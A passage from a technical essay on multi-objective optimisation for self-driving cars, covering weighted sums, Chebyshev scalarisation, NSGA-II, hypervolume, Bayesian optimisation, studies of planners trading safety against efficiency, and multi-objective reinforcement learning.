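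However, the result depends on which limits you try. Limits of 3, 6 and 9 would return E, B and A and skip C again. Each combination of limits also needs a separate search, so setting ten limits on each of four of the five objectives requires 10,000 searches.

The other method keeps the weights but replaces the sum with a maximum. Start from the ideal point, which combines the best value of every objective: 20 minutes and 1 near-crash. No policy achieves both. For each policy, work out how far it falls short of the ideal on each objective, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst values. Here the ranges are 10 minutes and 7 near-crashes. Then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest:

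$$\text{minimise } \max_i \; w_i \, \frac{f_i(\pi) - f_i^{\text{best}}}{f_i^{\text{worst}} - f_i^{\text{best}}}$$

This is the Chebyshev method, after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev.

| Policy | Shortfall in minutes | Shortfall in near-crashes | Largest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 | **0.77** |
| C | 0.50 | 0.43 | **0.50** | 0.93 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
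| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Chebyshev method selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, that is C, although B has the smallest sum of shortfalls. The method still selects C as long as the weight on minutes is between 0.30 and 0.53 of the total. Whatever the frontier's shape, the method can select any policy on it with some set of weights.

A maximum depends only on the worst objective, so a policy can tie with one that dominates it. A policy with 25 minutes and 3 near-crashes would dominate C, yet both have a largest shortfall of 0.50. Wilde and colleagues break such ties by adding the plain sum of the objectives, multiplied by a tiny constant.

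If a planner adjusts a trajectory continuously, minimising the largest weighted objective takes little more computation than minimising the weighted sum. The planner minimises an extra variable t and requires every weighted objective to be at most t. If it searches a network of road points, minimising the maximum is much harder. With a sum, the planner can keep only the best route to each junction, but with a maximum, a partial route that looks worse may turn out better, because the rest of the journey can change which objective is largest. The planner therefore has to store every undominated partial route, and the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all cases in reasonable time as the network grows.

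Kalavadia and colleagues get around the limits of weighted sums by repeatedly cutting a stretch out of a route and replanning it with an ordinary weighted sum. This works because the frontier for a short stretch often has no dent even when the frontier for the whole route does. On their largest indoor robot maps with three objectives, their method averaged 6.9 seconds against 84.5 for the exact method, with results 2.7% worse. A car that replans several times a second would need something faster, so weighted sums are likely to stay common inside vehicles even though their shortcomings are well understood.

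### Mixing two policies

There is a good reply on behalf of the weighted sum. A fleet that never uses C can mix B and E instead. If it uses B on 5/8 of its trips and E on the other 3/8, the averages are

$$\tfrac{5}{8}(22) + \tfrac{3}{8}(30) = 25 \text{ minutes}, \qquad \tfrac{5}{8}(5) + \tfrac{3}{8}(1) = 3.5 \text{ near-crashes}$$

That gives the same average time as C with half a near-crash fewer. Any share of B between 5/8 and 3/4 dominates C on average. Choosing at random between policies is called a lottery, and lotteries fill in every dent in the frontier. Sunberg and Kochenderfer rely on something similar when they draw their frontiers by joining neighbouring weighted-sum solutions with straight lines. A fleet can reach the points along such a line by mixing the policies at its ends, though perhaps not with any single policy.

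Whether the lottery is acceptable depends partly on whether people care about averages. A robotaxi company running thousands of identical trips a day may, but a passenger with a train to catch has to allow 30 minutes under the lottery and only 25 under C. Some objectives also don't average out when the car alternates between settings. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (2024), one objective is the largest distance the car strays from its intended line during a whole drive. If the car strays by at most 0.3 metres under one setting and 0.9 under another, alternating between them during a drive gives a maximum of 0.9.

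It also matters who bears the risk. A random draw on every trip gives everyone along the route the same expected exposure. A fleet that ran B in one district and E in another would have the same averages, but the first district would have five times as many near-crashes per kilometre. If a rule requires every trip to stay below 4.5 near-crashes per 1,000 km, B breaks it on five trips out of eight, and C never does.

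The lottery doesn't help with choices that can't be split. A family buying one car cannot buy five eighths of one model and three eighths of another. I would count missing C as a real loss in such cases, but as almost no loss for a large fleet on a fixed route.

### How normalisation changes the winner

Minutes and near-crashes have different units, so many engineers rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 before weighting it. The table above uses the usual method, min-max normalisation, which assigns 0 to the best value among the options and 1 to the worst. With equal weights, B has the lowest sum, 0.77.

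Adding a policy G that takes 40 minutes per trip and has no near-crashes changes the winner, even if nobody would choose G. The worst time rises from 30 to 40 minutes and the best near-crash rate falls from 1 to 0, so the ranges become 20 minutes and 8 near-crashes. B's sum is now 0.10 + 0.625 = 0.725, E's is 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625, and G's is 1. E now wins, although the trip times and near-crash rates of B and E are the same as before.

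This happens because equal weights on normalised scores implicitly value one near-crash at the range of minutes divided by the range of near-crashes. Adding G raises that value from 10/7, or about 1.4 minutes, to 20/8, or 2.5 minutes, which is past the switch at w = 2. Adding a useless option can have the same effect. A policy with 40 minutes and 8 near-crashes, which A dominates, would raise the value to 20/7 minutes and also make E win.

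The Chebyshev method has the same weakness. With G in the list, C and E both have a largest shortfall of 0.50, and the tie-breaking sum favours E.

Dropping dominated options before normalising removes only part of the problem, because G is on the frontier and would remain. It is better to fix the scale before looking at the options. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025), which tunes the software a car uses to detect its surroundings, first runs the settings that need the least and the most computation, then uses their results to normalise the others, so a new candidate cannot change the scale. Stating the exchange rate directly, in minutes per near-crash, also works, and lets others dispute the number.

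In a weighted sum of normalised scores, gains on other scores can offset a loss on even the most heavily weighted one. *Waypoints Matter* (2026) ranks settings of a trajectory generator with weights of 0.70 for reliability, 0.20 for the number of candidate trajectories, 0.08 for their length and 0.02 for their variety. Reliability has the largest weight because a generator that often finds no valid trajectory is unsafe. But if all four scores run from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.35 in the score for number of candidates offsets a loss of 0.1 in reliability.

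### Evolutionary search

That study tested 449 settings on five maps, which took 8 days and 14 hours of computing. Such an exhaustive grid grows quickly with each added parameter. Ten values for each of five parameters make 100,000 settings. Evolutionary methods try fewer settings by building new ones from the best so far, and they search for the whole frontier at once instead of finding one point per set of weights.

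The best-known genetic algorithm for computing a frontier is NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II), which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues proposed in 2002. Stenger, Ritschel and colleagues used it in *What is the Best Way to Optimally Parameterize the MPC Cost Function* (2022) to tune a controller that steers a simulated car and sets its speed. The controller repeatedly predicts the next stretch of driving and chooses the inputs with the lowest cost, which is a weighted sum. The search varied five of the weights and judged each setting by three objectives measured over the finished drive: speed error, distance from the lane's centre and acceleration.

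1. Choose 100 settings at random and simulate a lap with each.
2. Make 100 new settings. Each starts at a random point between two existing ones, and then changes slightly at random.
3. Simulate the new settings and pool them with the old ones.
4. Sort the pool into layers. The settings that nothing dominates form the first layer. Set them aside, and those that nothing now dominates form the second, and so on.
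5. Keep the best 100, layer by layer. If only part of a layer fits, keep the settings with the most space around them.
6. Return to step 2, for 50 rounds in all.

Pooling old and new settings prevents a good setting from being lost just because its successors are worse. *Route Optimization under Port Congestion and Carbon Reduction* (2026), which uses NSGA-II for freight, gives the sorting effort as proportional to the number of objectives times the square of the population. For three objectives and 200 settings, that is about 120,000 comparisons, which take negligible time compared with simulations of 20 seconds each.

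Step 5 uses crowding distance, which is the gap between a setting's two neighbours on each objective, divided by that objective's range and summed over all objectives. The ends of the layer count as infinitely far from their neighbours, so they always stay. Among the invented policies, the first layer is A, B, C and E. B's neighbours are A and C, which gives 5/10 + 4/7 = 1.07. C's neighbours are B and E, which gives 8/10 + 4/7 = 1.37. If there were room for only three policies, NSGA-II would keep A, C and E and drop B, even though no weighted sum can choose C and B has the best weighted sum across the widest middle range of weights.

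A more recent paper, *HCOMC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses NSGA-II to plan how a simulated car joins a two-lane highway while a car already on the highway makes room. The search covers where to merge, along what path, and how the other car cooperates. Its objectives are the braking that the rear car would need if the front car stopped suddenly, the fuel that the two cars burn, and efficiency. The efficiency score is the merging car's gain in acceleration plus a "politeness factor" times its neighbours' gain or loss. This factor sets how much the neighbours' acceleration counts relative to the merging car's, but the frontier doesn't show that trade-off because both are combined in one objective. The car can carry out only one manoeuvre, so the planner also needs a rule for picking one solution from the frontier.

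### Hypervolume and Bayesian search

To compare two search methods, researchers need a score for a whole set of options. The usual one is hypervolume. Choose a reference point that is worse than every option on every objective, and measure the region that lies between the frontier and that point. In symbols, for a set P and a reference point r,

$$HV(P) = \text{volume of } \{z : z \le r \text{ and some } p \in P \text{ has } p \le z\}$$

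where the inequalities apply to every objective. With two objectives it is an area. Take 32 minutes and 10 near-crashes as the reference point for the invented policies. Between 20 and 22 minutes, A covers a strip 2 near-crashes high. B covers 5 between 22 and 25 minutes, C covers 6 between 25 and 30, and E covers 9 between 30 and 32. The total is 4 + 15 + 30 + 18 = 67. Without C it would be 62, so C adds 5. D adds nothing.

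Hypervolume increases when options in dents in the frontier are included, but its value depends on the reference point. E alone contributes 6 of the total hypervolume of 67, and moving the reference point to 40 minutes raises its contribution to 30.

Bayesian optimisation uses hypervolume to decide which setting to try next. It suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation, because it uses extra computation to choose each one carefully. Stenger, Ritschel and colleagues applied it to the same controller. They began with five random settings and computed the frontier of the results. They then fitted a Gaussian process to each objective. This statistical model predicts the score of an untested setting and the uncertainty of that prediction.

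Many methods next look for the setting with the greatest expected hypervolume improvement:

$$\text{EHVI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[HV(P \cup \{x\}) - HV(P)\big]$$

Suppose A, B and E have been tested, and the model gives an untested setting an even chance of turning out like C or of taking 27 minutes with 6 near-crashes. The first result would add 5 to the hypervolume and the second would add nothing, because B dominates it, so the expected improvement is 2.5. A setting with a mediocre but very uncertain prediction can have a higher expected improvement than one with a slightly better, more certain prediction, so the search also explores uncertain settings. With Gaussian processes, the expectation is an integral over all the objectives, and *BOFormer* (2025) points out that this multidimensional integral takes a lot of computation.

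Stenger, Ritschel and colleagues mostly chose which settings to simulate by drawing one random function from each model, running NSGA-II on those functions, which take almost no time to evaluate, and picking the resulting candidates that would add the most hypervolume. After simulating these, they updated the models and repeated the process. Some settings made the simulated car stray more than 1.5 metres from its path or fail to finish the lap, so they produced no scores. The team gave these settings a pessimistic score, the model's prediction plus three standard deviations, which steers the search away from the failures without creating a sudden jump in the data.

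The best method depended on the simulation budget. Up to about 290 simulations, the best Bayesian version had the largest hypervolume. At about 950, NSGA-II was ahead. After about 1,430, random sampling had the best median. These results come from ten runs of each method on one simulated road, with five parameters. More parameters would probably make the problem harder for random sampling, but the result is a reason to include it in any comparison.

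The more recent perception study, which normalises by the cheapest and most expensive settings, also uses multi-objective Bayesian optimisation. It reuses results from easy driving conditions so that hard ones need fewer trials. Most work on real machines is simpler. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 hardware studies, of which 57 used standard Bayesian optimisation with a single objective and most tuned fewer than ten parameters.

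### Frontiers grow with the number of objectives

All the methods above become less useful as the number of objectives grows, because fewer options dominate each other. To see how fast in a simple model, take n options whose scores on d objectives are random and independent, with no ties, and let M(n, d) be the average number that no other option dominates.

With one objective, only the best option survives, so M(n, 1) = 1. With more, line up the options from best to worst on the last objective. The option in place k can only be dominated by one of the k − 1 ahead of it, since all the others are worse on that objective. Those ahead already beat it there, so it survives only if none of them is also better on all the remaining d − 1 objectives. In other words, it has to be on the frontier of the first k options for those d − 1 objectives. That frontier has M(k, d − 1) members on average, and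 because the scores are independent, the option in place k is as likely as any other to be one of them. Its chance is M(k, d − 1)/k. Adding up the chances gives

$$M(n,d) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{M(k,\,d-1)}{k}, \qquad M(n,1) = 1$$

For two objectives this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

| Objectives | Average number undominated out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |

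The five objectives of safety, efficiency, comfort, cost and emissions are not independent, and the way they are correlated affects the size of the frontier. Fuel use and running cost rise together, so counting both adds few options. Shorter travel times tend to come with more near-crashes, which makes the frontier larger than the formula for independent objectives predicts. Adding an objective that is pure noise would still take the frontier from 7 options to 29, so an objective that researchers measure badly can fill the frontier with options that are there by chance.

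In the driving data of Elayan and Kontar, 43 of about 18,700 moments (0.23%) were undominated. By the formula, independent random scores on three objectives would leave about 55 undominated, which is a second reason not to read much into that share.

Large frontiers also make evolutionary search less effective. In a random pool of 200 settings, about 6 are undominated with two objectives and about 67 with five. Sorting the pool into layers by dominance then does much less to separate good settings from bad ones, and the spacing between settings has more influence on which ones survive.

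The same problem is harder in route planning, where the number of undominated routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and large road networks can have thousands (Salzman, Hernández Ulloa et al., 2026, *Multi-Objective Search*). That is too many to choose from sensibly, so many algorithms return an approximate frontier, a shorter list in which every omitted option has a stand-in that is at most some percentage worse on each objective. With a tolerance of 20%, B and E are enough to represent the invented policies. B stands in for A, taking 10% longer, and E stands in for C, taking exactly 20% longer. The tolerance can differ between objectives, and probably should, since 20% more crashes are harder to accept than 20% more minutes.

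## Frontiers measured in simulation and in real traffic

Measuring a frontier for real driving software requires running the software many times at each setting. In 2020, Sunberg and Kochenderfer did this for several planning methods on the same simulated freeway to find out whether a car that works out what kind of drivers surround it can be both safer and more efficient. Planning software has changed a great deal since then, but researchers are still studying this question.

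### A lane-change test with a known upper limit

The automated car starts in the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway and has to reach the leftmost lane within 1,000 metres, among up to ten other cars. The other drivers follow standard formulas for speed and lane changes, with settings that vary by driver. The most timid driver wants to travel at 100 km/h with a two-second gap and gives the neighbours' acceleration as much weight as their own. The most aggressive wants to travel at 140 km/h with a one-second gap and gives the neighbours' acceleration no weight. The automated car has exact data on every car's position and speed, but not on these settings.

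In each time step of 0.75 seconds, the planner's reward is

$$[\text{lane reached within 1,000 m}] - \lambda\,\big([\text{someone brakes hard}] + [\text{someone drives too slowly}]\big)$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Hard braking means more than 4 metres per second squared, and too slowly means below 54 km/h. Both penalties apply to any car, so the planner also pays for braking that it forces on others.

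The weight λ sets how many reached lanes it takes to offset one unsafe step. If the only way to reach the lane risks one hard brake, the planner gains by trying at λ = 0.5 even if the brake is certain, but at λ = 8 it gains only if the chance of the brake is below one in eight.

At every step, each planner simulates 1,000 possible futures, up to 30 seconds ahead, and spends most of this search on the actions that look best so far. The planners differ only in their assumptions about the other drivers, so any difference between their results comes from those assumptions.

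| Planner | Assumption about the other drivers |
|---|---|
| Normal-driver | Everyone has the same average settings |
| Random-driver | Settings change at random at every step, so watching a driver teaches nothing |
| Best-guess | The average of the current estimates for each driver is exactly right |
| QMDP | Each driver's settings are uncertain now, but will be known after one step |
| POMCPOW | Each driver's settings are uncertain, and further watching will narrow them down gradually |
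| All-knowing | The planner has every driver's true settings |

The normal-driver and random-driver planners are the baselines. The best-guess planner, QMDP and POMCPOW estimate each driver's settings while driving. They keep up to 5,000 guesses per driver, use each one to predict the driver's next move, and give more weight to the guesses whose predictions were accurate. The all-knowing planner, which no real car could use, shows how much better the others could get with perfect information.

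Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran each planner at λ = 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 5,000 simulations per setting. They plotted the share of runs in which the car reached the lane against the share in which any car did something unsafe. With 5,000 runs the standard error of each share is at most 0.7 percentage points.

The normal-driver planner was overconfident, often reaching the lane but causing many unsafe events. The random-driver planner was safe but conservative, and it did not reach the lane in more than 80% of runs at any setting. Compared with these baselines, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. These figures measure the gap between the curves along the safety axis and the success axis. The 50% gain is possible only where a baseline succeeded in at most two thirds of runs, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

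Testing each planner at only one setting could not have shown this, because the random-driver planner would have looked safer and the normal-driver planner more efficient.

The more elaborate methods helped more when drivers were less predictable. When aggressive drivers were aggressive in every respect, a driver's speed also indicated the gap they would accept, and the best-guess planner, QMDP and POMCPOW all came close to the all-knowing planner. When these traits were unrelated, QMDP clearly beat the best-guess planner, POMCPOW beat QMDP, and all three fell well short of the all-knowing planner. Real drivers are probably somewhere in between, and a correlation of 0.75 gave intermediate results.

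The planners also performed fairly well when their assumptions about drivers were wrong. Performance fell when drivers varied more widely than assumed, but hardly at all when they varied less. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore advise overestimating the variation among drivers rather than underestimating it.

### Kinks in the curves, and a world without crashes

A weighted sum can only find points on the convex hull of the frontier, so a curve through its solutions should have no dents, but several of these curves had them. In two cases, the curve doubled back at λ = 2. Putting more weight on safety had reduced the number of successful runs without making the runs safer, so an earlier setting dominated the new one.

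Sunberg and Kochenderfer give three possible reasons for the dents. The reward penalizes every unsafe step, while the chart only records whether a run had any, so a run with three hard brakes is penalized three times but counts once on the chart. The search is also random and stops after a limited number of simulations. Finally, every planner except perhaps POMCPOW would give an inexact answer even with unlimited computing time.

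They have a more specific explanation for the two worst kinks. A planner with a heavier penalty drives more cautiously and takes longer to get across, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. If it caused 20% fewer hard brakes per kilometre but drove 40% more kilometres, it would cause 12% more hard brakes per run. Hard braking per kilometre did fall as λ rose at both kinks, which fits this explanation. Whether λ = 2 was a bad setting therefore depends partly on whether you count unsafe events per run or per kilometre.

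The simulation contains no crashes, because the simulated drivers always brake in time and the planner may not choose any action that would leave it unable to stop if the car ahead braked at full force. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found no suitable model of how human drivers behave just before a collision. They also expect a real car to have a separate system for preventing crashes.

The safety axis shows hard braking and slow driving, which are surrogates for safety. The experiment is good evidence that inferring drivers' dispositions leads to fewer abrupt manoeuvres. It is much weaker evidence about crashes, because many involve inattentive drivers and the simulation has none. Sunberg and Kochenderfer name the driver models as the study's main weakness, since other researchers developed them to reproduce large traffic flows rather than individual drivers.

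### A frontier from recorded traffic

Elayan and Kontar used recordings of real traffic instead of simulated drivers. The US Department of Transportation filmed the traffic at two sites in Washington, D.C. and released the trajectories in January 2025. At four junctions in the Foggy Bottom district, automated cars made four left turns in a row. On half a kilometre of Interstate 395, 21 cars with driver assistance, which a person has to supervise, all kept to one lane.

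For every time step of an automated car, Elayan and Kontar computed five measures and rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, separately for the kinds of traffic they compared. They then combined them into three scores, all of which should be high:

- **Safety** is 1 minus a risk measure, which rises as the car gets closer to another road user than is usual in such a situation. A neural network estimates the usual distance, with an average error of 6.4 metres.
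- **Efficiency** is the average of two scores, one for a short gap to the car ahead and one for how little the car behind amplifies the automated car's accelerations.
- **Interaction** is the average of a score for low jerk and a score for gentle braking.

The table compares the 43 undominated time steps, 0.23% of the total, with the rest.

| | Safety | Efficiency | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
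| Mean score, undominated steps | 0.920 | 0.944 | 0.756 |
| Mean score, all other steps | 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.502 |
| Median headroom | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Elayan and Kontar fitted a smooth surface through the 43 undominated steps and measured room for improvement from it. They conclude that the cars could improve most on interaction.

The higher means in the first row are almost inevitable. Filtering by dominance removes the steps that others beat on every score, so the remaining steps would average higher even if the scores were random numbers.

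A bigger problem, as with the car boxed in at a busy junction, is that the time steps are not alternatives open to one car. Elayan and Kontar compare the interaction headroom of a car slowing for a left turn with that of moments when a car may have been moving steadily. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the whole frontier consists of 4.3 seconds of driving. A car could reach the frontier just before braking hard for a red light that it should have seen earlier. A policy's scores cover whole trips, and combining the best moments from different trips doesn't produce a policy that anyone could follow.

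Safety and efficiency conflict here partly because of how the scores are defined. Moving closer to the car ahead raises the efficiency score and tends to lower the safety score, whether or not it shortens the trip, because neither score includes travel time. The paper's formula also gives headway as a distance, so a car crawling five metres behind another in a jam scores better on that part of efficiency than one following at 30 metres in fast traffic.

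The interaction score measures the car's own jerk and braking, which earlier sections counted as comfort, so it has little to do with other people. A car that drove smoothly past a waiting pedestrian without slowing would get a perfect score. The headroom of 0.45 is therefore better read as showing that these cars brake and jolt more than they do at their smoothest moments, which is unsurprising in data with many left turns.

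Efficiency and interaction are also equal-weight averages, so the frontier still contains weighted sums. A step that scores 0.9 for jerk and 0.5 for braking gets the same interaction score as one that scores 0.5 for jerk and 0.9 for braking, although a passenger might much prefer one of them. Rescaling makes this worse, because a single extreme reading changes how much every other reading counts. If one step has ten times the jerk of any other, nearly all the rest get a jerk score above 0.9, and their interaction scores depend mostly on braking. Where a car had no vehicle in front or behind, Elayan and Kontar filled in the missing values from similar moments, so some scores are partly based on data from other cars.

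A fairer version would compare steps from closely matched situations, such as left turns at the same junction with a similar gap in the oncoming traffic. Another way is to compute the alternatives. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* does this for the actions open to one car at one moment, using the epsilon-constraint method to approximate their frontier. The frontier shows how much the risk to a pedestrian rises as the risk to another vehicle falls, and the car could carry out every option on it.

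### Does better prediction still move the whole curve?

More recent studies reach more conditional conclusions than the 2020 experiment. The clearest test is *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), which combined two planners with eight ways of predicting other road users' motion and ran every combination through 50 simulated scenes. The scenes came from real recordings and were chosen because the car and another road user would reach the same spot within three seconds of each other. One predictor was perfect because it replayed what the other road users actually did. Three were neural networks of very different sizes, three were smaller versions of those networks, and one extrapolated current motion.

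The single-forecast planner acts on only the most likely prediction. The contingency planner prepares for several predictions and keeps its first moves the same for all of them until it becomes clear which is right. The table gives average speed in metres per second and the share of scenes with a collision. Bold marks the combinations that no other combination dominates on these two measures, excluding perfect prediction.

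| Predictor | Single-forecast planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.2, 12% | 8.6, 2% |
| MTR | 8.9, 12% | **8.4, 8%** |
| MTR-Mini | 9.2, 16% | **8.2, 2%** |
| Wayformer | 9.4, 14% | 8.2, 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | **9.4, 10%** | **8.3, 4%** |
| AutoBot | 9.5, 14% | 8.2, 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | **9.6, 14%** | 8.1, 4% |
| Extrapolation | 8.9, 18% | 7.9, 4% |

Perfect prediction dominates every other predictor with the contingency planner, as the 2020 results would suggest, but not with the single-forecast planner, where Wayformer-Mini is faster and has fewer collisions. Bouzidi and colleagues also found that MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, often led to better driving than the full version despite being slightly less accurate. They suspect that a planner performs worse when its predictions jump around from one moment to the next, which standard accuracy tests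 don't measure.

One collision is 2% of the scenes, so most differences between predictors amount to one or two collisions. The difference between planners is clearer, since the contingency planner had fewer collisions with each of the eight predictors, 19 in total compared with 55. It was also slower every time, so it moved along the frontier between speed and collisions rather than improving both.

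*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It tests planners that predict and plan together, running each one with its own predictions, with perfect ones and with none. On 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes, one planner, DIPP, scored 77.65 out of 100 with its own predictions, 79.02 with perfect ones and 56.86 with none. On 80 harder scenes, with jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic, it scored 21.25, 12.90 and 13.07, so perfect predictions were no better than none.

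A wider choice of manoeuvres did help on the hard scenes. When the team raised the number of candidate paths in their own rule-based planner from 15 to 60, including paths into other lanes, its score rose from 42.00 to 63.66 on the hard scenes and slipped from 92.28 to 91.60 on the ordinary ones. According to *CaRL* (2025), the underlying benchmark weights route completion, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort 5:5:4:2 and then multiplies by penalties for collisions and similar failures, so you can't tell from a higher score which objective improved.

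I think the two sets of results fit together. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's planners simulated other drivers with the same formulas that governed those drivers, so any information about a driver's settings was immediately useful. Such information isn't guaranteed to help a planner that learned to drive with its own flawed predictions. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined the internals of learned driving models and found that correcting their predictions often produced safer plans, but that the models detected the critical vehicle too late in near-collisions.

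Recent results for planners that reason explicitly about others' intentions still resemble those of 2020. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) let a simulated car infer an opponent's intentions at an intersection from camera images as well as from its motion. The collision rate fell from 1.57% to zero in the more dangerous of two scenarios, with about the same efficiency. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) still uses QMDP, running it in real time to choose among nine manoeuvres with uncertainty estimates from a learned predictor.

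The freeway test didn't require the car to probe other drivers, which limited POMCPOW's advantage over QMDP. Probing is needed for a left turn across oncoming traffic, where edging forward can show whether someone will yield. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a planner that probed in this way had no collisions in 20 runs and got stuck in one, the lowest rates of the methods compared. With so few runs, a planner with a true collision rate of 14% would still have a one in twenty chance of having no collisions.

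The benefit of better reasoning about uncertainty can also go entirely to one objective, such as safety. *HyPlan* (2025) was generally the safest planner in its comparison but took the longest to reach its goal, while a learned policy was the quickest but much less safe, so neither dominates the other.

### Points instead of curves

Few of these recent comparisons vary a weight across a range of values, as Sunberg and Kochenderfer did. Bouzidi and colleagues report only one setting of each planner, so the single-forecast planner might, if tuned to be more cautious, reach 8.6 metres per second with as few collisions as the contingency planner.

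Retuning a single method can greatly change its balance between safety and progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a method that corrects the paths of a learned planner. On 36 test routes, removing the term that rewards progress cut collisions from 10 to 2, but the car covered much less ground and completed only 15 of the routes. Retuning can also have a much milder effect. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) revises a plan when the estimated risk of a collision passes a threshold, and lowering that threshold reduced collisions with only a slight loss of progress.

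The type of test also affects which point on the frontier looks best. An open-loop test scores a plan against a recording without carrying it out, while a closed-loop test lets the car drive and face the consequences. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight methods on both. The open-loop progress score predicted closed-loop success better than the open-loop collision score, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. Very cautious methods ranked highly in the open-loop test but lost points in the closed-loop test for driving slowly and running out of time. Eight methods is a small sample, but the result suggests that tuning a planner on open-loop scores will make it too cautious.

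Simulators can also get the ranking wrong. *TreeIRL* (2025) tested four planners in simulation and on real roads in Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars. On the road, TreeIRL, which combines a tree search with a learned scorer, dominated the tree search alone on three measures. Both averaged 8.88 metres per second, but TreeIRL had two to four times better safety and drove 13.4 miles between jerky events, compared with 2.8 for the tree search alone.

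In simulation, TreeIRL was safer but less comfortable than DriveIRL, a planner that relies on a learned scorer without the search. On the road, TreeIRL was both safer and more comfortable. DriveIRL went 6.4 miles between jerky events, less than half as far as TreeIRL, but this comparison rests on about 10 events for DriveIRL and 20 for TreeIRL, and the difference is just short of statistical significance.

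## Training a driving policy for many trade-offs

The planners in the freeway experiment choose each action by searching ahead, so each new point on a frontier needs only a new value of λ and another batch of simulations. A learned policy's trade-off is usually fixed during training, which is slow. Each driving policy in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) took 8 to 10 days to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, a frontier with ten points would take about three months. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is meant to produce policies for many trade-offs from one training run.

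### One reward per objective

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy observes the situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. The training algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more total reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less than earlier ones.

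Most driving studies add safety, speed and comfort into one reward before training starts, often with flaws that a later section examines. The multi-objective version keeps a separate reward for each objective, so the expected total is a list of numbers too:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_t\Big], \qquad \mathbf{r}_t = \big(r_t^{(1)}, \dots, r_t^{(d)}\big)$$

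Higher is better for every entry, so quantities to be minimised carry a minus sign. A user chooses a trade-off by supplying weights w that add up to 1, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum w · V.

Weighted sums suit reinforcement learning because the weighted total for a trip equals the sum of the weighted rewards at each step, so the algorithm can credit each action with its own share. The Chebyshev method, which minimises the largest shortfall, can't be split into steps this way. If a trip has 3 units of delay in its first step and 3 units of discomfort in its second, the larger of the two totals is 3, but adding the larger value at each step gives 6. Most studies therefore use linear weights, even though these can't reach policies like the invented policy C, which lies in a dent in the frontier.

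### Choosing which weights to train on

Generalised policy improvement with linear support (GPI-LS) is one way to cover the trade-offs. It trains several policies in turn and picks the objective weights for each new one where the possible gain is largest.

The invented policies illustrate this, again with a score of minutes plus w times near-crashes. Suppose each training run finds the policy with the lowest score for its value of w.

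1. Training for time alone gives A, and training for near-crashes alone gives E.
2. A and E tie at w = 10/7, where both score 31.4. Training at that weight gives B, which scores 29.1.
3. B ties with A at w = 2/3 and with E at w = 2. Training at those weights finds nothing better, so the search stops.

Five training runs have found A, B and E, the only policies that any weight can select.

The method only needs to check the ties. A policy's score is a straight line in w, so the best score among the trained policies is made of straight pieces that meet at ties. The best score that any policy could reach is the lower edge of many such lines, which is a curve that bends downwards. The gap between this curve and each straight piece is therefore largest at one end of the piece.

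If there are several ties, GPI-LS has to estimate the gain at each before spending a training run on it. It does so by combining the policies it already has:

$$\pi^{\text{GPI}}(s; w) \in \arg\max_a \max_{\pi \in \Pi} q_w^{\pi}(s, a)$$

where $q_w^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the weighted reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and following π from then on. In each situation, the combined policy takes the action with the highest value under any of the trained policies. With accurate values, it does at least as well as every one of them. Its lead over the best of them is a cheap estimate of how much another training run could gain at that weight.

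### One policy that takes the weights as an input

A preference-conditioned policy is a single neural network that receives the weights on the objectives along with its observations of the road. The simplest way to train one is to draw new weights at random for each simulated trip. What the network learns about steering or braking under one set of weights then helps it under the others.

Many studies train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. With several objectives, one round works like this:

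1. Draw weights w, drive with the current policy, and store the separate rewards.
2. For each action, estimate the advantage on every objective, meaning how much more of that reward followed than a second network, the critic, had predicted.
3. Combine the advantages into one number, $A_t = w \cdot \hat{\mathbf{A}}_t$.
4. Adjust the network's parameters θ to increase

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, w)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t, w)}$$

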